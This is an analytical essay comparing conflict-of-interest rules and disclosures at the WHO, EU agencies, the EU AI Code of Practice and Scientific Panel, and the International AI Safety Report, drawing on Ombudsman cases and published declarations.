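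The WHO's 2009 Emergency Committee attracted suspicion because its membership was secret. On 11 June 2009 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic after consulting the committee. Her declaration triggered dormant vaccine contracts. The WHO named only one of the committee's 16 members, its chair John Mackenzie, and said that secrecy would protect the others from outside influence. Cohen and Carter confirmed the names of three members, including Monto, who had received US$3,000 in speaking fees from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in 2009.

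The secrecy also harmed people who had no part in the decision. David Salisbury chaired the WHO's advisory group on immunisation, whose membership was public. He told the BMJ that many people assumed his group had advised on the pandemic declaration, and that journalists had subjected its members to "unfair personal abuse".

Chan replied to the BMJ on 8 June 2010. Mara (2010) reported in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* that she denied commercial interests had entered her decision-making, even "for one second". Two days later, the WHO expressed regret that it had not listed the advisers' industry ties in the 2004 guidance, according to *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

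On 10 August 2010, when Chan declared the pandemic over, the WHO published the names of the committee's members. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts. Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* quotes the WHO's statement that none of these interests justified excluding anyone, even partially. That may well have been right, but the public had waited more than a year to learn who the members were and what interests they had declared.

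An external committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the WHO's response. Its 2011 report for the WHO, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*, found no evidence of malfeasance, but found that the WHO lacked "sufficiently robust, systematic and open" procedures for conflicts of interest and had not managed the Emergency Committee's potential conflicts in time. The reviewers accepted that the WHO had kept the members' names secret to protect them, but concluded that the secrecy had made people think the WHO had something to hide. The WHO usually named the members of its expert committees only after their work was finished, which worked for a one-day meeting but not for a committee that served for months.

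Cohen and Carter pointed out that some 13 of the review's 29 members came from the roster of experts from which the WHO draws its emergency committees, and that one of them, Mackenzie, would have been reviewing his own committee's work. He later resigned from the review and gave evidence to it instead. The review committee also opened its plenary sessions to the media and published embarrassing criticisms of the WHO, so its finding that nobody acted corruptly deserves some weight. However, that finding does not settle whether Hayden should have written the guidance.

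The rules that followed would have dealt with some of these failures. If the WHO published the 2004 text as a guideline today, it would have to publish Hayden's ties to Roche, and staff would have to consider excluding him from the recommendations on antivirals. The two-week public notice dates from the 2014 revision. Emergency committees are treated differently, because the WHO does not class the Director-General's temporary recommendations in an emergency as guidelines. Committee members must still declare their interests, but the Guidelines Review Committee does not check that these are published.

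### How completely WHO guidelines report interests

In *Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017) checked how closely the WHO had followed its publication rule. They took every guideline that the Guidelines Review Committee had approved and the WHO had published in English between January 2007 and November 2016, then removed superseded versions, which left 176. Two researchers independently recorded what each document reported about interests and funding.

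Of the 176 guidelines, 157 (89 per cent) reported on the interests of outside contributors. Among those 157:

- 75 stated that nobody had a conflict of interest
- 57 reported at least one conflict
- 25 reported on declarations without making clear whether anyone had a conflict

Of the 57 guidelines in which an expert had a conflict, 45 described what the WHO had done about it and 12 did not. In 34 of the 45, the WHO had kept the expert out of deliberating on or writing recommendations. Only 90 of the 157 guidelines explained how staff had assessed the declarations.

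WHO guidelines reported on interests more often than those of other medical publishers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which 65 per cent of the guidelines in a large US database reported declarations. Among WHO guidelines, 92 per cent of those it developed alone reported on interests, compared with 79 per cent of those it developed with partners. The WHO's lowest annual figure was 67 per cent, in 2010, when it was defending itself over H1N1.

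One of the study's authors worked at the WHO, but the counts come from published documents that anyone can check. The study cannot show whether the experts declared everything, or whether staff were right to find no conflict in 75 guidelines. It also counts a guideline as having reported on interests even if the guideline includes very little about them. In WHO's *Annex 3. Declarations of interests*, from one guideline, many experts have only the entry "No interests declared". That entry is proper for someone with no relevant ties, but a reader cannot check whether it is true.

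### What EU agencies publish

Two EU science agencies let the public read the declarations themselves. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in the food chain, posts individual forms online, and EU law requires it to publish certain declarations. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines, has a database where readers can look up an expert by name and open the declaration.

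EFSA's *Declaration of interests* for Agustín Reyna, a member of its management board, shows how much detail such a form can contain. The form, which Reyna submitted on 24 July 2026, has nine headings, including investments, employment, consultancy and research funding. He entered "No interests" under seven of them. Under employment, he reports working since 26 August 2010 for BEUC, the European consumer organisation. He is now its director general, and the job provides more than 25 per cent of his annual earnings. He also lists a seat on a European Commission advisory board for agriculture and food, which he has held since January 2025 and which adds nothing to his earnings. For each interest, he states whether it relates to a close family member.

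A reader can check these entries against other sources. If Reyna had left out a directorship, anyone who knew about it could notice and tell EFSA, which contacts people when it learns of information that does not match their declaration. A reader cannot check a WHO summary this way, because a missing directorship could mean either that the expert failed to declare it or that staff read about it and judged it irrelevant. Readers of the EFSA form can also tell a main job from an unpaid seat and see when each began.

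On EFSA's form, "more than 25 per cent" could mean anything from just over a quarter of someone's income to all of it, and the form gives no sums in euros. It has a place for the person's own opinion on whether they have a conflict, but not for EFSA's assessment. A good WHO summary does report what the organisation decided, for example that an expert left the room during the discussion of a drug. A reader needs both kinds of document to judge the interest and the response to it.

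Publishing declarations of interests also means that outsiders don't have to request them. Cohen and Carter used freedom-of-information law to request the declarations of two experts who had given presentations to the European Medicines Agency in 2002, when it was deciding whether to license Tamiflu. Both experts had featured in Roche's marketing material. The agency could not provide either declaration.

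## Checking the EU: the Code's chairs and contractors, and the EU Scientific Panel

The European Commission set a conflict-of-interest rule in July 2024 for the outside experts who would lead the drafting of the Code, and another in March 2025 for the EU Scientific Panel, whose 60 members advise on enforcement. The panel's rule is far more detailed, and the Commission has to publish the panel members' declarations of interest but not the drafters'. The WHO, by contrast, is strictest with the people who have the most control over a text.

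### What the Code's chairs had to declare

The AI Office recruited the chairs and vice-chairs through an open call, for which academics and other independent experts could volunteer until 25 August 2024. It selected them for their expertise, ability to do the job and independence. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* states that a chair or vice-chair "must have no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity. Candidates had to send a CV and declare any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting.

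Like the IPCC and the WHO, the AI Office therefore asked for declarations before appointing anyone, when it could still turn people down. The word "indirect" broadens the question, possibly to include a grant to the candidate's institute or a spouse's job at an AI developer, but the AI Office did not define the term.

The test sounds stricter than the WHO's because it doesn't allow a chair to have a conflict, but it also means the AI Office can only accept or reject a candidate. Suppose a professor of machine learning volunteers as a chair while a Google grant pays for two of her doctoral students. The grant could affect her independence, so on a strict reading the AI Office must reject her. Rejecting everyone like her would exclude many of the people who know how companies test their models. If the AI Office instead decides that the grant is harmless, she will lead every discussion in her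 group, including those on requirements that Google opposes.

The WHO would probably refuse to appoint the professor as chair, but it could accept her as an ordinary member and have her leave the room for some agenda items. The call does not mention recusal, divestment or any other condition under which the AI Office could accept someone. A reviewer who wants a particular expert therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the expert's ties do not matter.

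The call also sets no look-back period or minimum amount, so candidates may declare their interests inconsistently. One candidate might list a job at an AI developer that ended in 2022 while another omits it, and candidates have to guess whether a few hundred euros' worth of Microsoft shares count.

The call also does not require chairs to update their declarations, although the AI Office expected the drafting to take nine months. If a vice-chair had applied for a job at OpenAI in January 2025, they would have been bound only by a general undertaking to act independently and in the public interest, which leaves unclear whether they had to report the application. An IPCC author would have to report it promptly.

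Applications closed on 25 August and the Commission named the 13 in September, so the AI Office had at most about five weeks to read the declarations, compare them with the CVs and ask about gaps.

The Commission also did not pay the chairs, though it expected them to work on the Code every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods. Not paying them kept them financially independent of the Commission. But it favoured experts whose employer or funder would let them spend months on the Code, and that employer or funder may have its own views on what the Code should require. The Commission would have learned about such backing more reliably by asking who would pay for candidates' time than by asking a general question about indirect interests.

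### An option to publish

The AI Office told candidates that it might publish the declarations and CVs of the people it appointed. This did not require it to publish any of the 13 declarations. The Commission did announce the names and roles of the 13 appointees.

The call shows that the AI Office required a declaration from every chair and vice-chair, but not what they declared, how the AI Office assessed it, or whether the AI Office ever used its option to publish. None of this suggests that any of the 13 hid an interest, but nobody can judge their independence from the rule alone.

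Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, any EU citizen or resident can request a document from the Commission, which has 15 working days to reply. Mateus Carvalho used this law to ask the AI Office which civil society groups had taken part in drafting the Code and how they had contributed. The Commission might refuse a request for the chairs' declarations because the law protects personal data. But the candidates knew from the start that their declarations might become public, so its case for refusing would be weaker than that of the IPCC, which promises its authors confidentiality.

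The AI Act, which dates from June 2024, requires every member of the EU Scientific Panel to make a public declaration of interests, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Act has no such requirement for people who draft a code of practice. When the AI Office wrote the call a month later, it could have applied the Panel's rule to them but chose a weaker one.

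Keeping the forms private was understandable, because the AI Office needed unpaid volunteers quickly and publication might have put some off. Recruitment for the panel suggests that this risk was manageable, since the Commission filled all 60 seats even though publication was compulsory and it could take no more than three people from any one country. The comparison is imperfect because panel members can be paid and most will have less to do than the chairs did.

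### What the other participants had to disclose

The chairs and vice-chairs worked from the comments of a much larger group. Over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany.

Every organisation had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of groups that try to influence EU policy. Companies also had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, and campaign groups and rightsholder associations had to show that they represented the people they spoke for. Academics and other independent experts took part as individuals and had to prove only their expertise. Under the call, they had to declare their interests only if they wanted to be a chair or vice-chair.

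This is reasonable for organisations, because everyone knows that Microsoft's delegate is there to defend Microsoft. But independent experts' comments carry weight because nobody is supposed to be paying for them. A professor who had consulted for an AI developer could have argued for weaker testing requirements while appearing neutral, and the chairs and other participants might not have known about the consultancy.

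Participants could not easily check on each other either. The AI Office only reserved the right to publish their names, as it had with the chairs' declarations. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. Instead she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

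The AI Office also invited the companies that build the models to separate workshops with the chairs. It promised to give the minutes to all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that it never did. US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. The companies were lobbying openly for themselves, which is not a conflict of interest. But if only the chairs and the AI Office heard their arguments in full, everyone else had to rely on the chairs to weigh those arguments fairly, and so had good reason to want to know the chairs' interests.

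### The contractors and their ties

The AI Office also hired contractors to help with the drafting process, using a 2022 framework contract with three organisations: the French consultancy Wavestone (which led the group), the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. In its call, the AI Office described such work as logistical and administrative, but its examples included "consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors dealt with stakeholders, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments that would feed into the Code.

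The contractors' interests matter because they help summarize the comments, and anyone who condenses hundreds of comments has to leave out most of the detail. A contractor who cut the publishers' objections to one line and gave Google's a full page could influence a draft without making any decisions about it. The chairs could presumably read the original comments, but the fact that they hired help with summaries suggests they didn't have time to read them all.

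Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three contractors had ties to companies the Code would regulate:

- In 2023 Wavestone announced that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
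- Accenture, a much larger consultancy, bought Intellera in April 2024. In early 2025 Accenture called itself a key partner of technology companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- CEPS had Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, and CEPS offers them a say in its research priorities.

An earlier report stated that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. That may be literally true. If French companies paid Wavestone to install Copilot, they were its clients and Microsoft was only a partner. Wavestone's tie to Microsoft would then not appear on a form that required a list of clients.

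Wavestone's potential gain from a weaker Code is uncertain. It benefits when companies adopt Copilot, so it might lose business if strict rules delayed Microsoft's products in Europe. But it also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules bring in more of that work. Whichever effect is larger, Wavestone had a commercial stake in the Code, and a reasonable person could question its objectivity, so it had at least a potential conflict of interest.

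### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 4 June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were filing a complaint about Wavestone and Intellera with the European Ombudsman that day. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. The Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration in EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions.

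The Commission had rules it could have used. It specified in its tender that the firms involved "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that might harm their performance of the contract. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, it must reject a contractor whose conflicting interest could affect its ability to work impartially, and the 2022 framework contract required the contractors to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts.

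The Commission also asked bidders for the work on the Code whether they had a conflict of interest. This is a poor question, because it lets bidders decide what counts as a conflict. Wavestone could have answered "no" in good faith if it thought a partnership with Microsoft would not affect its work. The IPCC and the WHO ask their experts for facts, such as jobs, shares and grants, and leave the judgement to a reviewer.

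Christoph Demmke is a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who has co-written a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament. He gave Corporate Europe Observatory a more cautious opinion than the campaigners'. He said that the Commission has wide discretion to hire consultants and that a tie to a company is not automatically a conflict of interest, but that these ties could be a political or democratic problem without being illegal. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had judged those ties acceptable or made its own checks.

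Those are the right questions, and neither the Commission nor the contractors have answered them in public. The Commission did not respond to the campaigners before they published their report. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had done, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not reply. Kroet notes that the Commission later denied a different accusation, that technology companies had better access to the drafting.

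The outcome of the complaint is unknown, as a web search turns up no decision by the Ombudsman and no reply from the Commission. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None of the three is about the contractors. One concerns the Code, but it examines possible gaps between the Code and the AI Act, for example on reporting energy consumption. The Ombudsman could have closed the complaint by then, declined to open an inquiry or dealt with it in some other way.

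Two older cases suggest how the Ombudsman and the Commission treat such ties. In November 2020 the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, criticised the Commission for hiring BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how bank supervisors should take account of environmental and social factors. She concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" in checking for conflicts, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*.

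In 2023 the Commission went further with a study of EU merger policy that it had commissioned from a consultancy specialising in competition law. While the Ombudsman was looking into a complaint, the Commission ended the contract because people might perceive the result as biased, without requiring proof that the consultancy was biased. The European Ombudsman (2023) then closed the case as no longer needing an inquiry.

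If the Commission had applied the same standard here, it would at least have had to explain why it kept Wavestone. It could have argued that a consultancy writing a study draws its own conclusions, whereas Wavestone only supported the 13 people who drew them. That argument depends on how much Wavestone's summaries shaped what the chairs read. The Commission could show this by publishing some of the summaries alongside the original comments.

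There is no evidence that the contractors slanted anything. The campaigners did show that the Code changed in the companies' favour. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that providers should not always have to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. But ordinary lobbying is enough to explain this. The companies could put their case to the chairs in the workshops, and the US government was also pressing the Commission, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral, since it campaigns against corporate influence, but the companies themselves announced most of the ties it lists.

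The complaint also came late. The Commission published the Code five weeks after Kroet's article, so even an unusually fast decision could have changed only how the Commission chooses future contractors.

### The stricter rule for the EU Scientific Panel

The European Commission's Regulation 2025/454, dated 7 March 2025, contains a rule that covers most of what the rule for the Code left out. The new rule applied only to the panel, although the Code was still months from completion.

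| | Chairs and vice-chairs of the Code | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Drafters | Advisers |
| Ties ruled out | Any interest that could affect independence | Working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect independence, during the term |
| Interests to declare | Direct and indirect interests related to the Code | Any interest that may compromise independence, or that others may reasonably believe does |
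| Close family | Not mentioned | Included |
| Updates | Not mentioned | Before appointment and whenever circumstances change |
| Handling of conflicts | No procedure beyond selection | The secretariat identifies and manages them |
| Penalty for breaking the rule | Not mentioned | Appropriate measures, including dismissal |
| Publication of declarations | Optional | Compulsory |
| Pay | None | For certain tasks that the AI Office requests |

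The ban on working for providers covers the clearest cases without any need for judgement, and candidates had to meet it both when they applied and during their term. Members must also declare any other interest that people may reasonably perceive as a threat to the member's independence. This is close to the definition of a potential conflict of interest. It is easier to apply than the call's requirement that chairs have no such interest at all, because a member can declare a tie and still serve.

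Applying the ban on contracts takes some judgement. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, so the regulation sensibly covers only contracts that could affect a member's independence. The AI Act also defines "provider" broadly enough to include public bodies as well as companies, so a university that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market could count. Most panel members work at universities, and the Commission may have to decide whether a professor is independent when another department at the same university built such a model.

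Suppose a robotics professor applies to join the panel while her husband works for Mistral, a French AI developer. Her application must include a declaration of interests, which must list his job because the regulation covers close family. She must update the declaration before her appointment, and the secretariat must then publish it with her CV on a Commission website "without undue delay".

A few months later, the AI Office asks the panel for advice on one of Mistral's models. For each such task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It has to consult the panel's chair and consider possible conflicts, so it would presumably choose members other than the professor. If she had left her husband's job off the form, the AI Office could dismiss her and the Commission could replace her from a reserve list of candidates who had met the criteria but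 were not appointed.

The regulation also limits what she can learn about Mistral's competitors. A rapporteur needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) to ask a company for confidential information. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors receive the information, and they must first declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose. These limits address a kind of conflict of interest that the call for the Code did not mention, in which an expert's position gives someone else an unfair advantage.

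The Commission also had much longer to examine the candidates for the panel. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months later. For the Code, it had taken about five weeks at most.

### Gaps in the panel's rule

The European Commission's web page on the panel lists all 60 members and links to a single PDF with their biographies and declarations of interests. A reader can check each member's biography against their declaration for a job or board seat that appears in only one of them, as with the forms that EFSA publishes.

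How much a reader learns depends on how the members filled in their forms. The regulation sets no look-back period or minimum amount and does not require members to state sums or dates. It leaves the form's design to a template the Commission attached to its call for applicants. A member who writes "research funding from industry" has declared an interest, but a reader needs the company's name and the year to tell whether the interest matters for a particular model.

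The regulation does not ban past jobs, shares or grants from philanthropic funders, nor does it oblige anyone to sell shares. Members must declare these interests if they could reasonably raise doubts, and the secretariat, which manages potential conflicts, must decide what to do about them. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The office that receives the panel's advice therefore also helps to judge the advisers, much as IPCC Bureaux and WHO staff review the experts they want to work with.

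The biggest gap is recusal from votes on qualified alerts, the formal warnings about a model that are the panel's most powerful tool. The Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks, but members can start work on an alert on their own initiative. The alert then needs the votes of at least 31 of the 60 members. The regulation does not require a member with shares in the company, or in its main competitor, to abstain. It leaves this to the panel's rules of procedure, which must cover voting, put the principles of independence into practice and be public. An explicit duty to abstain in those rules would close the gap.

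The regulation also does not require the secretariat to publish how it handles an interest. A reader can learn that a member has declared shares, but may not learn that the Commission kept the member off a task because of them. WHO guidelines have the opposite weakness, since they often describe how staff handled a conflict but do not include the expert's declaration form.

The secretariat also does not have to keep old versions of the declarations online, although anyone judging a past text needs to know what interests the experts had when they worked on it. If a member sells some shares in 2027 and updates the form, someone who examines a 2026 alert in 2028 may find only the newer version.

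The four people who helped lead the work on the Code and now sit on the panel, among them Yoshua Bengio, have been subject to both of the Commission's rules. The Commission must publish the declarations they made as panel members. These are a useful clue to their interests while drafting the Code, but not a substitute for the forms they submitted in 2024. For example, a grant that ended in early 2025 could have mattered for the Code but be missing from a form completed in 2026.

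### The Ombudsman's AI cases in 2026

Outsiders have played a larger part in enforcing the EU's rules on interests than the text of those rules suggests. In 2026 the Ombudsman dealt with a complaint about the Commission's AI envoy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish businessman who has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. The choice was controversial by 9 June 2026, when Luca Bertuzzi reported on it for Euronews in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026).

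The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply to the groups that had objected, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. In the same piece, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that Snabe held numerous board positions and owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Shari Hinds of Transparency International EU called on the Commission to withdraw the appointment. Both are campaigners, and their account of Snabe's interests is an accusation rather than a finding.

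The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page from 12 November, concerns whether the Commission followed its staff law and its rules on special advisers. Four civil society organisations brought the complaint, under which the Ombudsman lists two possible failures, one to deal properly with conflicts of interest and the other to be open about decisions without being asked.

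As an envoy, Snabe does not write the Code or sit on the EU Scientific Panel, so neither rule for those experts applies to him. His case still shows why the wording of a ban matters. If he had applied to the panel, the ban on working for AI providers might have covered some of the board seats the campaigners describe, depending on the companies and his terms. It would not have covered his shares, which he would only have had to declare.

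The Ombudsman's other case concerned technical standards for AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that companies could use to comply with the AI Act. Such standards may eventually replace part of the Code, because a provider that follows a suitable one is legally presumed to comply. The complainant was again Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the letter that opened the inquiry, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The group objected that private bodies were writing rules with far-reaching effects and that the Commission had done too little to make the process open and accountable.

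Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and was trying to involve more civil society groups. She still urged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The complaint was about the process as a whole, so the decision does not settle whether the people who write the standards should declare their interests.

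Corporate Europe Observatory was behind the complaints about the Code's contractors and the standards bodies, and it also campaigned against the envoy's appointment. So the EU relies heavily on one campaign group to notice possible conflicts, and that group can only pursue ties it can find in public sources. Inquiries are also slow. The Ombudsman received the standards complaint on 16 July 2025 and decided it on 25 November 2026, more than 16 months later, while the AI Office had planned to draft the entire Code in nine months.

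## Checking the International AI Safety Report

The procedures for the Safety Report contain one sentence about contributors' interests and provide no form or reviewer to implement it. The EU asked the chairs of the Code for declarations, though it did not have to publish them. It is not clear that anyone asked contributors to the Safety Report for similar declarations.

### A principle without a procedure

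The UK government published the report's principles and procedures on 1 February 2024. Under paragraph 7, reports should be open about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", which includes writers and advisers. Taken literally, this commits the report to more disclosure than the IPCC, which keeps its authors' declarations confidential.

The document doesn't require contributors to declare their interests or assign anyone to review declarations. It sets no look-back period and has no provision for recusal. The UK government committed to publishing the names of the writers and senior advisers, but not their employers.

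When the UK government announced the principles, it said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. The principles have a lot in common with IPCC practice, including expert writers and a rule against recommending policies. But the UK did not copy the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which was by then more than twelve years old.

The Chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers, who guide the writers. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises the Chair on whom to pick. Governments and international organisations choose their own nominees for the Expert Advisory Panel. Reviewers from companies and civil society groups do not appear in the procedures, so only the general principle applies to them.

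The procedures were also meant to be temporary. The part on roles and disputes applied only to the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025, and the UK was supposed to review and update the whole document before any further reports. The government's web page for Bengio's report records only one change between February 2024 and July 2025, to the list of panel members. The Safety Report has since moved to its own website, and a newer version of the procedures may exist, but we have not found one. Anyone judging the 2026 edition therefore has to use the procedures written for the earlier reports.

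### Who hires the writers and who pays them

Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded, recruited writers for the interim report. Mila's *Call for applications* described the work as drafting one or more sections of one to ten pages, which would take one or two weeks full-time in March 2024. Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience. They also needed links to a leading academic programme or an AI civil society organisation, and could not work for a commercial company. Mila offered the writers pay and credit as co-authors.

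The bar on company employees is the nearest thing the Safety Report has to a conflict-of-interest rule. It is easy to apply, and broader than the EU Scientific Panel's ban, which covers only AI providers. But it deals only with a person's current job. Suppose an engineer left an AI developer in February 2024, kept US$2 million of its shares and applied to write about model testing. She would have been eligible, and the call included no question about shares. An IPCC lead author or a member of the EU Scientific Panel would have to declare such shares.

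The UK government funds the report. It awarded Mila £200,000 for the first report without a competition, on the grounds that only Mila could supply the service. It awarded another £720,000 for the 2026 edition, also without a competition, under a contract running from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained the need for the second contract in an April 2025 notice, *International Resource*. It said the AI Security Institute, a government body that hosts the secretariat, needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the people who would deliver the report.

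Bengio's foreword to the 2025 edition thanks the UK government for its operational support, but the opening pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions mention neither contract. They list no fee for any writer, do not indicate whether Bengio receives one, and name no other donor. IPCC authors, by contrast, are volunteers. Most of the Safety Report's writers also have a regular employer, and some of these, such as the KIRA Center and SaferAI, depend on grants. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that also depends on grants.

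Bengio therefore chooses the writers, and Mila, the institute he founded, receives the money to pay them. The contracts do not obviously reward Mila for any particular conclusion, and there is no evidence that they affected an appointment. But Mila may want the next contract, which the UK government awards. If that ever influenced the text, it would most likely be in a passage about the UK's own work, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of new models. One sentence about the contracts in each report would let readers take this into account.

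Such a sentence matters more because the UK has other roles in the report. DSIT's chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, sits on the Expert Advisory Panel as the UK's nominee. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at the AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. British officials therefore handle objections from other governments. UK civil servants have their own rules on outside interests, but the procedures contain no such rules for Mila's staff.

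In January 2025 DSIT promised to provide the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home. The UK was still providing the secretariat after the February 2026 summit in India, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### What readers learn about the contributors

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers besides the Chair, with their affiliations. Fourteen are at universities, five at research institutes or public agencies, and 12 at think tanks, non-profits and other private research organisations. The remaining two, lead writer Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, are listed as "Independent". The list doesn't include funding, shares or past jobs, and there is no statement of competing interests like those in medical journals.

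"Independent" is the least informative of these labels. It suggests that the person has no employer to name, but readers cannot tell from it who pays them or where they worked before. This matters more for Clare than for most contributors because a lead writer has more influence over the text than anyone except the Chair.

Labels can also change quickly. In January 2025 Sören Mindermann was the report's scientific lead, listed under Mila. That October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two short updates, listed him as "independent". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) did the same in November, but by February 2026 he was under Mila again. Each label may have been accurate at the time. But since Mila holds the contract to employ the writers, a reader might want to know whether he was working for it in between, and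 a declaration with dates would show that.

In a few cases the organisers did disclose more. Bengio's 2025 report notes that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed "prior to taking up her role at Meta". So the organisers recognised that a move to an AI developer matters to readers, and could report it in half a line. The note gives no dates, and readers cannot tell whether she was already discussing the job while she was advising. The IPCC treats a pending job application as a current interest for this reason. The notes also cover only jobs that people took after contributing, not jobs at AI companies that they had left before they started.

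Readers learn somewhat more about the Expert Advisory Panel, because the UK publishes its members' job titles. The July 2025 list mainly names officials and academics, but it includes a few business people, such as Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, whom Japan nominated. The list also describes South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, as an adviser to a Nigerian minister. Lee is a professor at Seoul National University, and the job title was evidently copied from Nigeria's nominee by mistake. The error is harmless, but it shows that published affiliations need checking.

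### How staff of AI developers took part

Bengio gave private-sector representatives no formal part in the interim report, explaining in a note at the end that he wanted "to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was incomplete, since Kitano was already on the panel. In the same note, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the next report, because they had driven recent progress and did research on risks.

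Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen, now including OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition. Both editions list the companies under "Industry" but do not name the staff involved.

It is sensible to ask people with an obvious interest to comment on a draft, as the WHO does when it consults an affected industry on a guideline. The most important thing to disclose about a company's reviewers is the company's name, so that the writers can discount the comments accordingly. But the 2026 edition does not include the comments, so readers cannot find out whether OpenAI asked for changes to a passage or whether the writers agreed.

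The 2026 edition also lists 71 "informal reviewers" without affiliations. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind. Both men's jobs are easy to look up, but their comments don't carry the industry label given to Google DeepMind's official comments. If the informal reviewers were the outside specialists who comment on early drafts, they commented before the panel and the companies saw a full draft, when the text was easiest to change.

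### Each role compared with an IPCC lead author

| Role | Who chooses them | Rule on personal interests | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC lead author | Working Group Bureau | Declaration before appointment, review, yearly updates | Name and affiliation |
| Safety Report Chair | UK government | General principle only | Name and affiliations |
| Writers | Chair | General principle; no company employees in the 2024 call | Name and affiliation, or "Independent" |
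| Senior advisers | Chair | General principle only | Name and affiliation |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations | General principle only | Name and job title |
| Secretariat | AI Security Institute and Mila | General principle; civil service rules for UK officials | Name and institution |
| Company reviewers | Procedures do not cover them | General principle only | Company name |
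| Informal reviewers | Procedures do not cover them | General principle only | Name |

An IPCC lead author and a Safety Report writer look much the same to an outside reader. The main difference is that someone at the IPCC has read a form listing the lead author's shares, grants and consulting work, and could have refused the appointment. The Safety Report may have had a similar check that nobody announced; Mila, for example, might have asked the writers about their interests when it hired them.

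Anyone can use the UK's Freedom of Information Act to ask DSIT about disclosure forms, and DSIT would normally have 20 working days to reply. A request could also cover forms that Mila holds on DSIT's behalf. DSIT might withhold personal details, but it would usually have to confirm whether any forms exist.

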